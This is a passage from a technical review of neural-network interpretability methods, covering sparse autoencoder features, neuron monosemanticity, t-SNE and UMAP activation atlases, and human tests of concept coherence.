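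They applied this to CLIP, using a linear classifier that identified 200 bird species with 79.9 per cent accuracy. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay, and the autoencoder returned a feature whose examples showed blue feathers. Suppressing this feature changed the prediction to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing a yellow feather feature changed another prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, and suppressing a feature for black markings changed a third from Canada warbler, which has a black necklace, to Wilson's warbler.

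DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on images without text. When a "sand" feature was suppressed at every position in a photograph, a classifier that labels each patch relabeled the sand as earth and water, and its other labels hardly changed. Suppressing a "car" feature in another scene removed the labels for the cars and also for a van.

These edits provide more direct evidence than a set of similar-looking examples, because when the researchers suppressed a feature, the model predicted a species without it. But Stevens and colleagues present individual cases found by exploring interactively, without success rates. It would help to know how often suppressing a feature has the expected effect, and how often an equally large shift in a random direction changes the predicted species.

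The comparison of CLIP and DINOv2 is more tentative. One CLIP feature responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian images, but its strongest ImageNet examples were lamps. Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from text gives CLIP cultural concepts that DINOv2 lacks. This is plausible, but DINOv2 could instead represent Brazil through a combination of features, or its autoencoder could have missed the concept.

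### Whether the dictionary contains concepts that people named

Researchers can also assess a dictionary by comparing it with concepts that people have already labelled. Rocchi and colleagues take these concepts from concept bottleneck models, which predict scores for named concepts, such as the attributes of a bird, and then predict the class from those scores. Each named concept has a weight vector $w_i$ in activation space.

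The concept cone of a dictionary is the set of all vectors that non-negative amounts of its features can produce:

$$\mathcal{C}_V = \Big\{ \sum_j \alpha_j v_j : \alpha_j \ge 0 \Big\}$$

In the two-dimensional example, the cone of the wheel and lettering directions is the 120-degree wedge between them. If a dictionary has captured the named concepts, their directions should lie in its cone or close to it, and a few features should be enough to rebuild each one. Rocchi and colleagues therefore look for the coefficients that minimise

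$$\|w_i - \alpha_i V\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\alpha_i\|_1, \qquad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

and define coverage as the share of the squared length of the concept directions that these combinations reproduce:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{\sum_i \|\alpha_i V\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|w_i\|_2^2}$$

They also measure $R^2$, the share of the variation in the concept scores that a linear function of the autoencoder's coefficients can predict. The table compares trained TopK autoencoders with untrained ones with random weights. CUB is a collection of bird photographs.

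| Model and data | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CUB | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Vision transformer, CUB | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| DINOv2, CUB | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DINOv2, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

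The random dictionaries have much better coverage, for the same reason that three directions can fill a plane. These dictionaries have twice as many features as dimensions, and by Wendel's theorem, the cone of that many random directions has an even chance of being the entire space. If it is, it contains every meaningless direction as well as every named concept. Rocchi and colleagues also conclude that high coverage alone is not evidence of a good dictionary.

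The low coverage of the trained dictionaries is harder to dismiss. On ImageNet, the cones for the two transformers reproduce only about 1 per cent of the squared length of the concept directions, so these dictionaries do not contain the named concepts in the geometric sense. This may be because the concept directions are classifier weights. The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations, because a good detector must also cancel out other concepts.

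The results are more favourable when measured by $R^2$. On ImageNet, training more than doubles $R^2$ for every model, so the trained features do carry information about the named concepts. The advantage is much smaller on CUB, where even random features predict the concept scores well.

The type of autoencoder matters too, and no type was best on every measure. On CUB, the version with the ordinary penalty had higher coverage than TopK (0.58 to 0.75, compared with 0.14 to 0.25) and a higher $R^2$. But TopK did better on all three models when Rocchi and colleagues tested whether the most active features matched the most active named concepts in each image.

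Rocchi and colleagues recommend about two features per dimension, far fewer than the 32 that Stevens and colleagues used. Larger dictionaries improved coverage and $R^2$, but the average feature resembled a named concept less closely. This resemblance measure penalizes any feature without a named counterpart, even a meaningful one, so it is a poor guide for discovering unnamed concepts, though a reasonable one for recovering a known vocabulary.

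### Simpler methods as baselines

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders with k-means, PCA and semi-NMF. It withholds the labels of ADE20K, a collection of scenes with labelled objects, while each method learns its concepts. It then finds the single concept that best predicts each labelled class, using a logistic classifier whose only input is that concept's coefficient.

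The autoencoder was no better than the other methods at reconstructing activations with few active concepts, but it was better at rediscovering the labelled classes. PCA, for example, found no direction for toilets, and its closest direction had no obvious meaning. This is good evidence for using autoencoders to find recognisable objects, and another reason not to choose a method by its reconstruction error. Such tests favour large dictionaries, though, because each class needs only one good match.

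The results are less favourable to autoencoders in language models. Shafran and colleagues steered text more effectively with semi-NMF parts than with autoencoder features, and the retrieval agent HARP described a passage's contents better. These tests measure different abilities, so they do not produce a single ranking, but they show that an autoencoder's larger dictionary does not guarantee more useful concepts.

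### Whether neurons already represent single concepts

Training a dictionary makes the most sense when the model's own units are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argues for this approach on the grounds that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In the paper's small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

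*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata had helped find the best-known example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons. The original interpretation was that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, while 99 to 100 per cent were in the new version. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. These results are strong evidence that the mixing in InceptionV1 was not an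 inevitable result of having too few neurons.

Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Many apparent mixtures arise because a neuron's role gradually widens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

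The example shows why the percentage is hard to interpret. Someone who looked only at the finished neuron might count two unrelated patterns, while someone who knew its history would count one. Cammarata bases the percentage on preliminary audits and acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the analyst considers.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) avoids some of this difficulty by examining what neurons contribute to the output. A transformer passes a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to that stream. A neuron can therefore respond to very different inputs and still make the same contribution. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper,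 a password-cracking program, and in a question about who wrote one of the Gospels.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another, so this result is consistent with the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. They also found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually required altering many neurons, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

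Sparsity is one of the main attractions of autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace how a model produces its output. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these experts to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent.

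Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. More impressively, when they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the performance that such a replacement could restore. They concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

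The sparsity result comes from one model. To test whether it generalises, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 per cent. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons in total.

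This is a problem for anyone who hopes to explain a prediction completely, neuron by neuron. It does not show that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate. The study also found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with k-means made the neurons look almost as selective.

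Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. An analyst studying an MLP therefore has good reason to inspect its neurons before training a dictionary.

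*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that superposition probably does occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own. It argues that compression is much more necessary there than in the MLP layers, and that superposition throughout the model would create too much interference. If that is right, a model can have clean MLP neurons and still have a residual stream that takes a large dictionary to describe. The autoencoders of Stevens and colleagues take the residual stream as input, so findings about MLP neurons do not make their features redundant.

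## Two-dimensional maps of what a network represents

A two-dimensional map gives an overview by placing similar activations, or similar features, near one another. A list of thousands of features does not show these similarities. On the map, a concept is a region, such as an area where every point responds to fur.

### How t-SNE and UMAP place points

Activations often have hundreds of dimensions, so a flat map has to discard most of their structure. PCA keeps the two directions with the most variation. The newer methods t-SNE (2008) and UMAP (2018) are instead designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours.

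t-SNE first turns distances into probabilities. For activations $a_i$ and $a_j$, it computes

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|a_i-a_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(-\|a_i-a_l\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ is smaller where points are crowded, so every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the analyst sets. Averaging the two directions and dividing by the number of points gives one value $p_{ij}$ per pair. The program then gives each activation a position $y_i$ on the plane, defines a similar quantity $q_{ij}$ in proportion to $1/(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)$, and moves the points to reduce

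$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Placing two close neighbours far apart makes this sum much larger. A pair of distant activations has a $p_{ij}$ near zero and adds almost nothing to it, so the map only loosely reflects how far apart distant groups are.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, gives each link a strength, and looks for positions on the plane that reproduce those strengths. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis and found that 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Many of the papers used these methods to judge distances between clusters, which neither method preserves well.

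### Turning an activation into a picture

A point on such a map represents a list of numbers, which feature visualization turns into an image. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the basic procedure. The program starts with random noise and uses derivatives to repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase a chosen quantity inside the network, such as the activation of one channel.

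The plain version produces fine-grained noise that activates the channel strongly but resembles no photograph. Olah and colleagues describe three remedies:

- Penalising fine detail removes the noise, but also discourages real edges.
- Randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step favours patterns that still work after small changes.
- A separate model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which details come from that model and which from the network under study.

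A synthesised image can separate what activates a channel from what only appears alongside it in photographs, but a single image may show only part of what the channel detects. For example, one channel's image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers generated several images that differed from one another, some had no eyes, which suggested that the channel mainly detected fur. Real photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

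### Building an activation atlas

An activation atlas combines the two techniques. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, built atlases of InceptionV1, the image classifier also known as GoogLeNet:

1. The program runs a million random ImageNet training photographs through the network and records the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
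2. UMAP places the million activation vectors on a plane.
3. The program lays a grid over the plane and averages the vectors in each cell.
4. Feature visualization produces an image for each average. The program can also draw a cell larger if it contains more activations.

In the last step, the usual objective would be the dot product of the image's activations $h$ with the average $v$. The drawback is that an image can score well just by producing large activations. Carter and colleagues therefore multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

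$$(h \cdot v)\left(\frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose $v=(1,0)$. The activation vector $(3,4)$ has a dot product of 3 with $v$ and a cosine of 0.6, while $(2,0)$ has a dot product of 2 and a cosine of 1. The first would rank higher by dot product alone. With $n=1$, the objective is 1.8 for the first and 2 for the second, so the second ranks higher because it points in exactly the same direction as $v$.

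Each cell also has a label showing which class it supports most. The program scores each class by activation times gradient, the rule from *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and averages the scores over the activations in the cell. The average ignores differences in context, and in early layers it is so small that the top class is fairly arbitrary.

### What the maps of InceptionV1 showed

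In mixed4c, a middle layer, one corner of the atlas contained animal heads. Further down, the heads gave way to fur and backs, then to legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then to bare ground, beaches and water. The other side contained many kinds of text, with people above the text. Fruit and other round foods formed another region, arranged mostly by colour.

The labels add information that the images lack. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but the regions for people supported classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", things people use or wear. Water without any visible animal supported "starfish" and "sea lion". This layer barely separated lakes from oceans, since labels such as "hippopotamus" and "stingray" appeared side by side.

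Atlases of different layers suggest how concepts develop. Layer mixed4a had a vague region for mammals, and by mixed4b animals and people had separate regions. In mixed4c, sand and water had separate regions, both supporting the class "sandbar". In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, a single image combined sand and water.

This resembles the "wheel on the road" concept that Kowal and colleagues found in VGG16. A combined concept is plausible because activations in later layers depend on larger areas of the photograph. But a cell containing separate activations for sand and water would also produce a combined image. Looking at the individual photographs that produced the cell's activations would distinguish the two explanations.

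### Predicting mistakes from class atlases

A class atlas shows only the activations relevant to one class. Carter and colleagues used two filters. The first keeps activations that support the class more than any other, which for "snorkel" leaves ocean scenes and colourful masks. The second keeps any activation that supports the class strongly, even if it supports another class more. This adds fish, which often appear near snorkellers. They arranged these smaller sets with t-SNE, which generally gave better results here than UMAP.

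To compare two similar classes, they plotted the difference in attribution horizontally and used t-SNE only for the vertical arrangement. When they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver", they found a round, shiny, metallic pattern on the scuba side whose strongest attribution was to "steam locomotive". The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", a pattern on the shark side seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

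This suggested an experiment in which the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top class changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". The researchers also added noodles to a photograph of a frying pan, hoping to change the top class to "wok", but the effect was weaker. This was to be expected, because the noodle pattern was nearer the middle of the plot.

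They then tried ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class in question. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about two in five photographs, or about half with the best corner and the most effective size. They also tested patches of random noise for comparison, because any patch hides part of the photograph.

These experiments are the best evidence that the atlases can reveal something about how a network makes decisions, because the researchers predicted specific errors and then produced them. The success rates don't measure how often an atlas leads to a correct prediction, because the researchers chose the examples by hand, tested one network, and report that many comparisons and patterns yield no effective patch. The researchers also relied heavily on attribution scores, and a list of activations sorted by the difference in those scores might have revealed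 the baseball pattern without any map.

### Mapping images by what mattered to the prediction

A network can assign two photographs with similar activations to the same class for different reasons. Fel and colleagues introduced the strategic cluster graph in their comparison of PCA, k-means and NMF. The graph arranges the images of a class by the importance of their concepts.

They find the concepts with NMF at the penultimate layer and measure importance with integrated gradients. The head after that layer is linear, so with a zero baseline, a concept's importance is its coefficient times its fixed weight for the class, as in ICE.

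In the earlier example, the wheel had a weight of 2 and the lettering a weight of 0, so an image with two units of wheel has the importance vector $(4,0)$ whether or not it also contains lettering. A map of activations would separate an image with lettering from one without, but a strategic cluster graph puts them at the same point. The graph uses UMAP to arrange the importance vectors and colours each image by its most important concept.

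Each concept on the map has a prevalence, which is how often it is the most important concept, and a reliability, which is the network's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90 per cent of the images. A "pile of round, yellow objects" was much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40 per cent. The 40 per cent figure may rest on a small sample, because all the concepts other than peel texture shared the remaining tenth of the images.

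The graph also helps explain mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and part of a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. Prevalence and reliability come directly from the importance vectors, so, unlike the visible shape of the clusters, they do not depend on UMAP.

### Maps of sparse autoencoder features

Recent maps often show the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of individual activations. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used UMAP to arrange 32,000 features of DINOv2 by their directions and coloured each by its importance for three tasks. Features for classifying images were spread across the map, while those for outlining objects and estimating depth were concentrated in smaller areas.

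The researchers warn that UMAP preserves only local geometry, so they also checked the pattern in the original space. The 100 most important features for each task were more similar to one another than random features were, which supports the clusters on the map. The wider spread for classification probably reflects the larger number of outputs the classifier computes.

They also found pairs of features with almost opposite directions, which seem to be the two ends of a single scale. A map based on similarity of direction would place these closely related features far apart.

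The same study proposes that concepts may be regions in activation space itself. Under this hypothesis, each activation is a sum of several mixtures. One mixture might place it near "rabbit" among animals, and another near "brown" among colours. The regions would lie around these typical examples. An area on a UMAP plot is not direct evidence for this, because the plot gives each point one location, so it cannot show the point's place in several mixtures at once.

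Other maps arrange features by their descriptions. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) maps 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2. GPT5-mini described each feature from the 16 contexts in which it was most active, and another model turned the descriptions into vectors. A version of UMAP with several levels of detail then arranged these vectors. At the coarser levels, the map shows only landmarks, which are the points that random walks between neighbouring points visit most often. An analyst can select a landmark and expand the features around it.

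One landmark expanded into 20 features, including groups for programming symbols, list separators and placeholder markers such as double angle brackets. The last group may be an artefact, because the prompt to GPT5-mini marked the active words with double angle brackets and several descriptions include these brackets as if they were part of the original text. More generally, this map places features with similar descriptions near each other even if the model uses them differently.

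In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) limit the map to features related to concepts the analyst has chosen, such as foods and animals. They show a UMAP plot of Gemma 2 2B features next to a graph called a ball mapper. To build the graph, the program covers the features with overlapping balls in the original space, draws each ball as a node, and links two nodes if their balls share a feature. One node contained features for sugar, honey and bees, connecting food with animals.

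The graph can also reveal errors in the plot. Two features related to music albums were each other's nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorted the distance between them. In the middle layers, UMAP showed two large clusters of features where the graph showed several smaller ones.

Some researchers use such plots more cautiously. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) maps features from models that detect suicidal thoughts in text, but treats the map as exploratory and does not use it to define groups.

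### Neighbours and distances on the map

Most measurements of distortion come from genomics, where researchers use UMAP and t-SNE to map cells by gene activity. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was consistently above 0.7, meaning that they shared fewer than 14 of the 30 cells on average. In groups of cells that were originally about equally far apart, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold.

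They conclude that such maps do more harm than good in exploring data. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) disagree in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*. They confirmed that the maps keep fewer than 40 per cent of a cell's ten nearest neighbours. But a cell's neighbours on the map were usually of the same type, and could be used to predict its type with more than 90 per cent accuracy, compared with less than 62 per cent for a two-dimensional PCA plot.

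Both results can be true, because a map can replace a cell's exact neighbours with other cells of the same type. An area of fur in an activation atlas could therefore reflect a real group of activations even if the order of the images within it means little. Both groups agree that the maps distort distances, and Lause and colleagues recommend using the original space to check any hypothesis drawn from a map.

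Better software will not entirely stop two-dimensional maps from misplacing neighbours. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for almost all patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. However, a trained network's activations are not a random pattern, so this result does not predict how many neighbours a particular atlas misplaces.

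### Clusters that look too separate

A t-SNE map can show a wide gap between two regions even if the network does not separate them sharply. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged, because the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of $p_{j|i}$.

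Suppose the distance between any two activations is 1 if they are in the same cluster and 3 if they are in different clusters. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance changes 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances become about 31.64 and 31.76. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same map. UMAP does not have this exact property, but its clusters also looked much the same in a similar test on real data.

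Two-dimensional maps can also hide rare patterns by mixing them with common ones. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. Yet Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP as better than PCA for finding outliers, partly because people did better with them in a user study. The two findings may concern different kinds of outlier. A point that belongs to no cluster may still stand out on a t-SNE or UMAP map, but the map cannot show how extreme it is.

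UMAP does not preserve density. This matters for the map of SmolLM2, which uses distance from dense groups as one sign that a feature is rare. It also matters for activation atlases that draw crowded cells larger. A large cell contains many sampled activations, but they may not be tightly packed in the original space.

Smooth paths across a map need the same caution. Carter and colleagues traced one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs, and another from a single person to a crowd. They drew these paths on the projection and say they do not know what the paths correspond to in the original space. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists non-existent trajectories among the known artefacts of these methods. An analyst could check whether the averages along a path are also neighbours in the original space, and whether the network's output changes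 gradually between them.

### Averages and missing activations

The average activation in a cell may not resemble any activation the network produces. In the earlier example, one image had only wheels, with activations $(2,0,2)$, and another had only lettering, with $(0,3,3)$. If the projection put both in one cell, their average would be $(1,1.5,2.5)$. Feature visualization could turn this average into a convincing image of wheels and lettering together, though neither photograph contains both. Showing real photographs from each cell, and how much their activations vary, would help analysts notice this.

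A clustering algorithm such as k-means would avoid some of these mixtures, because it groups activations in the original space. Carter and colleagues tried several such algorithms but found the resulting images harder to interpret. This is a reason to prefer the grid for browsing, but it doesn't show that the grid's averages are more faithful. Cell size is also somewhat arbitrary, and large cells can hide a pattern by averaging it with others.

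An atlas can only show patterns that occur in the sample. Suppose 1,000 of the million photographs have a watermark that covers a twentieth of the image. With one random position per photograph, only about 50 of the million activations would come from the watermark. If the map had 10,000 cells, the average cell would contain 100 activations, so the watermark's 50 might not fill even one. Sampling more positions from the photographs of a single class would make the watermark easier to find.

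Each activation has only one place on the map, so an atlas cannot show that a single activation contains fur, sand and water in different amounts. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that their method loses this structure and suggest that matrix factorization might help recover it.

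## Coherence: whether people see one thing in a discovered concept

Every method described so far ends with a person looking at examples and deciding what they have in common. A concept is coherent if people see one thing in those examples. This depends on the people as well as the concept, so researchers measure coherence by testing human participants or, increasingly, language models in their place.

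Coherence differs from nameability, which is whether different people describe a concept in the same words. The column of light on rippling water is coherent but has no common name. Coherence also differs from usefulness, which is whether an explanation helps people predict what the network will do. Asphalt is coherent and easy to name, but knowing that a network has a concept for it doesn't help anyone predict when the network will answer "police van".

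### Finding the intruder

In an intruder test, a participant sees several examples of one concept and one example that doesn't belong, and picks the odd one out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) traces the test to a 2009 study by Chang and colleagues, in which people looked for the word that did not belong to a topic. Participants don't have to put the concept into words, so the test can measure coherence separately from nameability.

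| Concepts | Participants | Examples per question | Correct by guessing | Intruders found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 30 people | 6 | 17% | 99% |
| Hand-labelled, in the same test | 30 people | 6 | 17% | 97% |
| CRAFT concepts | 36 experts / 37 lay people | 5 | 20% | 70% / 61% |
| CRAFT sub-concepts | 36 experts / 37 lay people | 5 | 20% | 75% / 67% |
| Sparse autoencoder features for text | The researchers themselves | 5 | 20% | 65% |

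Ghorbani and colleagues asked each participant 15 questions about ACE's concepts and 15 about hand-labelled ones. On average, participants answered 14.9 of the ACE questions and 14.6 of the others correctly. Both scores are too close to perfect for the test to show which set is more coherent.

The table also doesn't show that ACE's concepts are more coherent than CRAFT's. Fel and colleagues took each intruder from another concept of the same class, so participants couldn't find it by noticing an object from a different class. This probably accounts for some of the difference in scores.

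CRAFT finds sub-concepts by factorising a concept again. These sub-concepts raised accuracy by 4.6 points for experts (p = 0.18) and 6.0 points for lay people (p = 0.043). The two gains are similar, so the different p-values are not evidence that only lay people benefit.

In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues showed participants a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and asked which group it fitted better. Both experts and lay people chose the sub-concept about three quarters of the time (p < 0.001). This result is statistically stronger but less surprising, because a narrower group that contains the crop will usually look like a better match.

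People can sometimes do well on such tests without understanding the concept. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a related test, in which people see some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about what it detects. People should then have been right half the time, by chance, but they were right 60.0 per cent of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

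The participants had apparently used the weak examples to rule out the wrong answer. An earlier study rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable than the transformer because participants were 83 per cent accurate for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. The order reverses when accuracy is compared with each network's own baseline, as the gains are about 23 points for ResNet-50 and 27 for the transformer. The intruder test could have a similar weakness, because people can notice that one image looks different without knowing what the others share.

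### Naming a concept and pointing to it

Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether people agreed on what ACE's concepts were. Thirty participants first chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class, and picked the concept 95.6 per cent of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56 per cent used the most common word or a synonym, and 77 per cent of the descriptions used one of the two most common words.

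For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". They may all have noticed the same images, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about a photograph of someone seen from behind.

Colin and colleagues designed two tests without answer options. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and showed people nine images that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthesised image. Participants then either described the feature in their own words or clicked where they expected it in a new image.

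To score a click, let $p$ be the share of the image's pixels at which the feature is weaker than at the clicked point, and let $p_\mu$ be the same share for a point of average strength. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

so a click on a point of average strength always gets 0.5. For a feature confined to a small area, $p_\mu$ might be 0.8, and a click on a point stronger than 90 per cent of the image would score 0.75.

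After excluding careless participants, the researchers analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The median click score was 0.86 for a transformer trained on labelled images. Four newer models of similar size, trained for general use, scored between 0.71 and 0.80. People also agreed less about how to describe the newer models' features. The newer models classified images better, but this did not make their features easier to interpret.

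Models whose features covered smaller areas tended to score higher. The scoring rule is unlikely to have caused this, because it makes high scores harder to get on such features. Random clicks would score 0.35 on average in the example above, but 0.5 for a feature with $p_\mu = 0.5$. The correlation is only suggestive, because it is based on six models.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions.

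### Predicting what the network will do

In a prediction test, people study a network's predictions and explanations of them, then try to predict its answers for new images. Fel and colleagues used an existing benchmark with three tasks. In one, participants try to discover a bias in a network that tells huskies from wolves. Another uses leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart, and the last uses a network's confusing mistakes on red foxes and kit foxes.

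The utility score is the participants' average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means no gain. Saliency and Grad-CAM are heat-map methods that don't use concepts.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
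| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

For huskies and wolves, people who saw CRAFT's explanations averaged 94 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for those who saw none. This is strong evidence that concepts can help people understand a network. For leaves, CRAFT did only slightly better than the best heat maps.

ACE did worse than Grad-CAM on all three tasks, although people had found almost every intruder among ACE's concepts. So coherent concepts aren't necessarily useful. ACE doesn't show where a concept occurs in a particular image, so CRAFT without its maps is the fairest comparison, and it still did better than ACE on every task.

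No method beat the baseline on the foxes. People without explanations were right 60 per cent of the time, while those with CRAFT averaged 52 per cent and those with ACE 47 per cent, both close to chance.

The most likely reason is that the two foxes have the same parts. A heat map over the face, or a concept that looks like "fox ear", may look much the same whichever answer the network gives. A useful explanation would have to show a subtle difference in shape or fur, and why the network sometimes gets that difference wrong. Even people who saw only the images and predictions did no better in the third session than in the first, so the network's rule was hard to learn from examples too. The explanations may have made matters worse by distracting people from cues they would otherwise have used.

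Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP with a more specific question. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, then showed participants an explanation and asked whether the border had affected the prediction.

With CRP, people correctly said yes in 89.1 per cent of cases where the border mattered and no in 72.6 per cent of cases where it did not. Grad-CAM came second, with 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Integrated gradients did little better than guessing, with 53.7 and 49.7 per cent.

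Yet participants rated CRP's explanations the least clear. They rated integrated gradients among the clearest and were most confident in the answers they based on it. Achtibat and colleagues suggest that CRP gave people more information than they could comfortably process. Asking people whether an explanation is clear therefore cannot replace testing them with a question that has a known answer. Participants were also told which artefact to look for, so the study does not show that they would have discovered the border themselves.

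### Coherent examples that mislead

The main objection to tests of coherence is that a convincing set of examples can suggest the wrong meaning. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found an example in neuron 221 of BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about historical events with dates, and among sentences from novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and bags.

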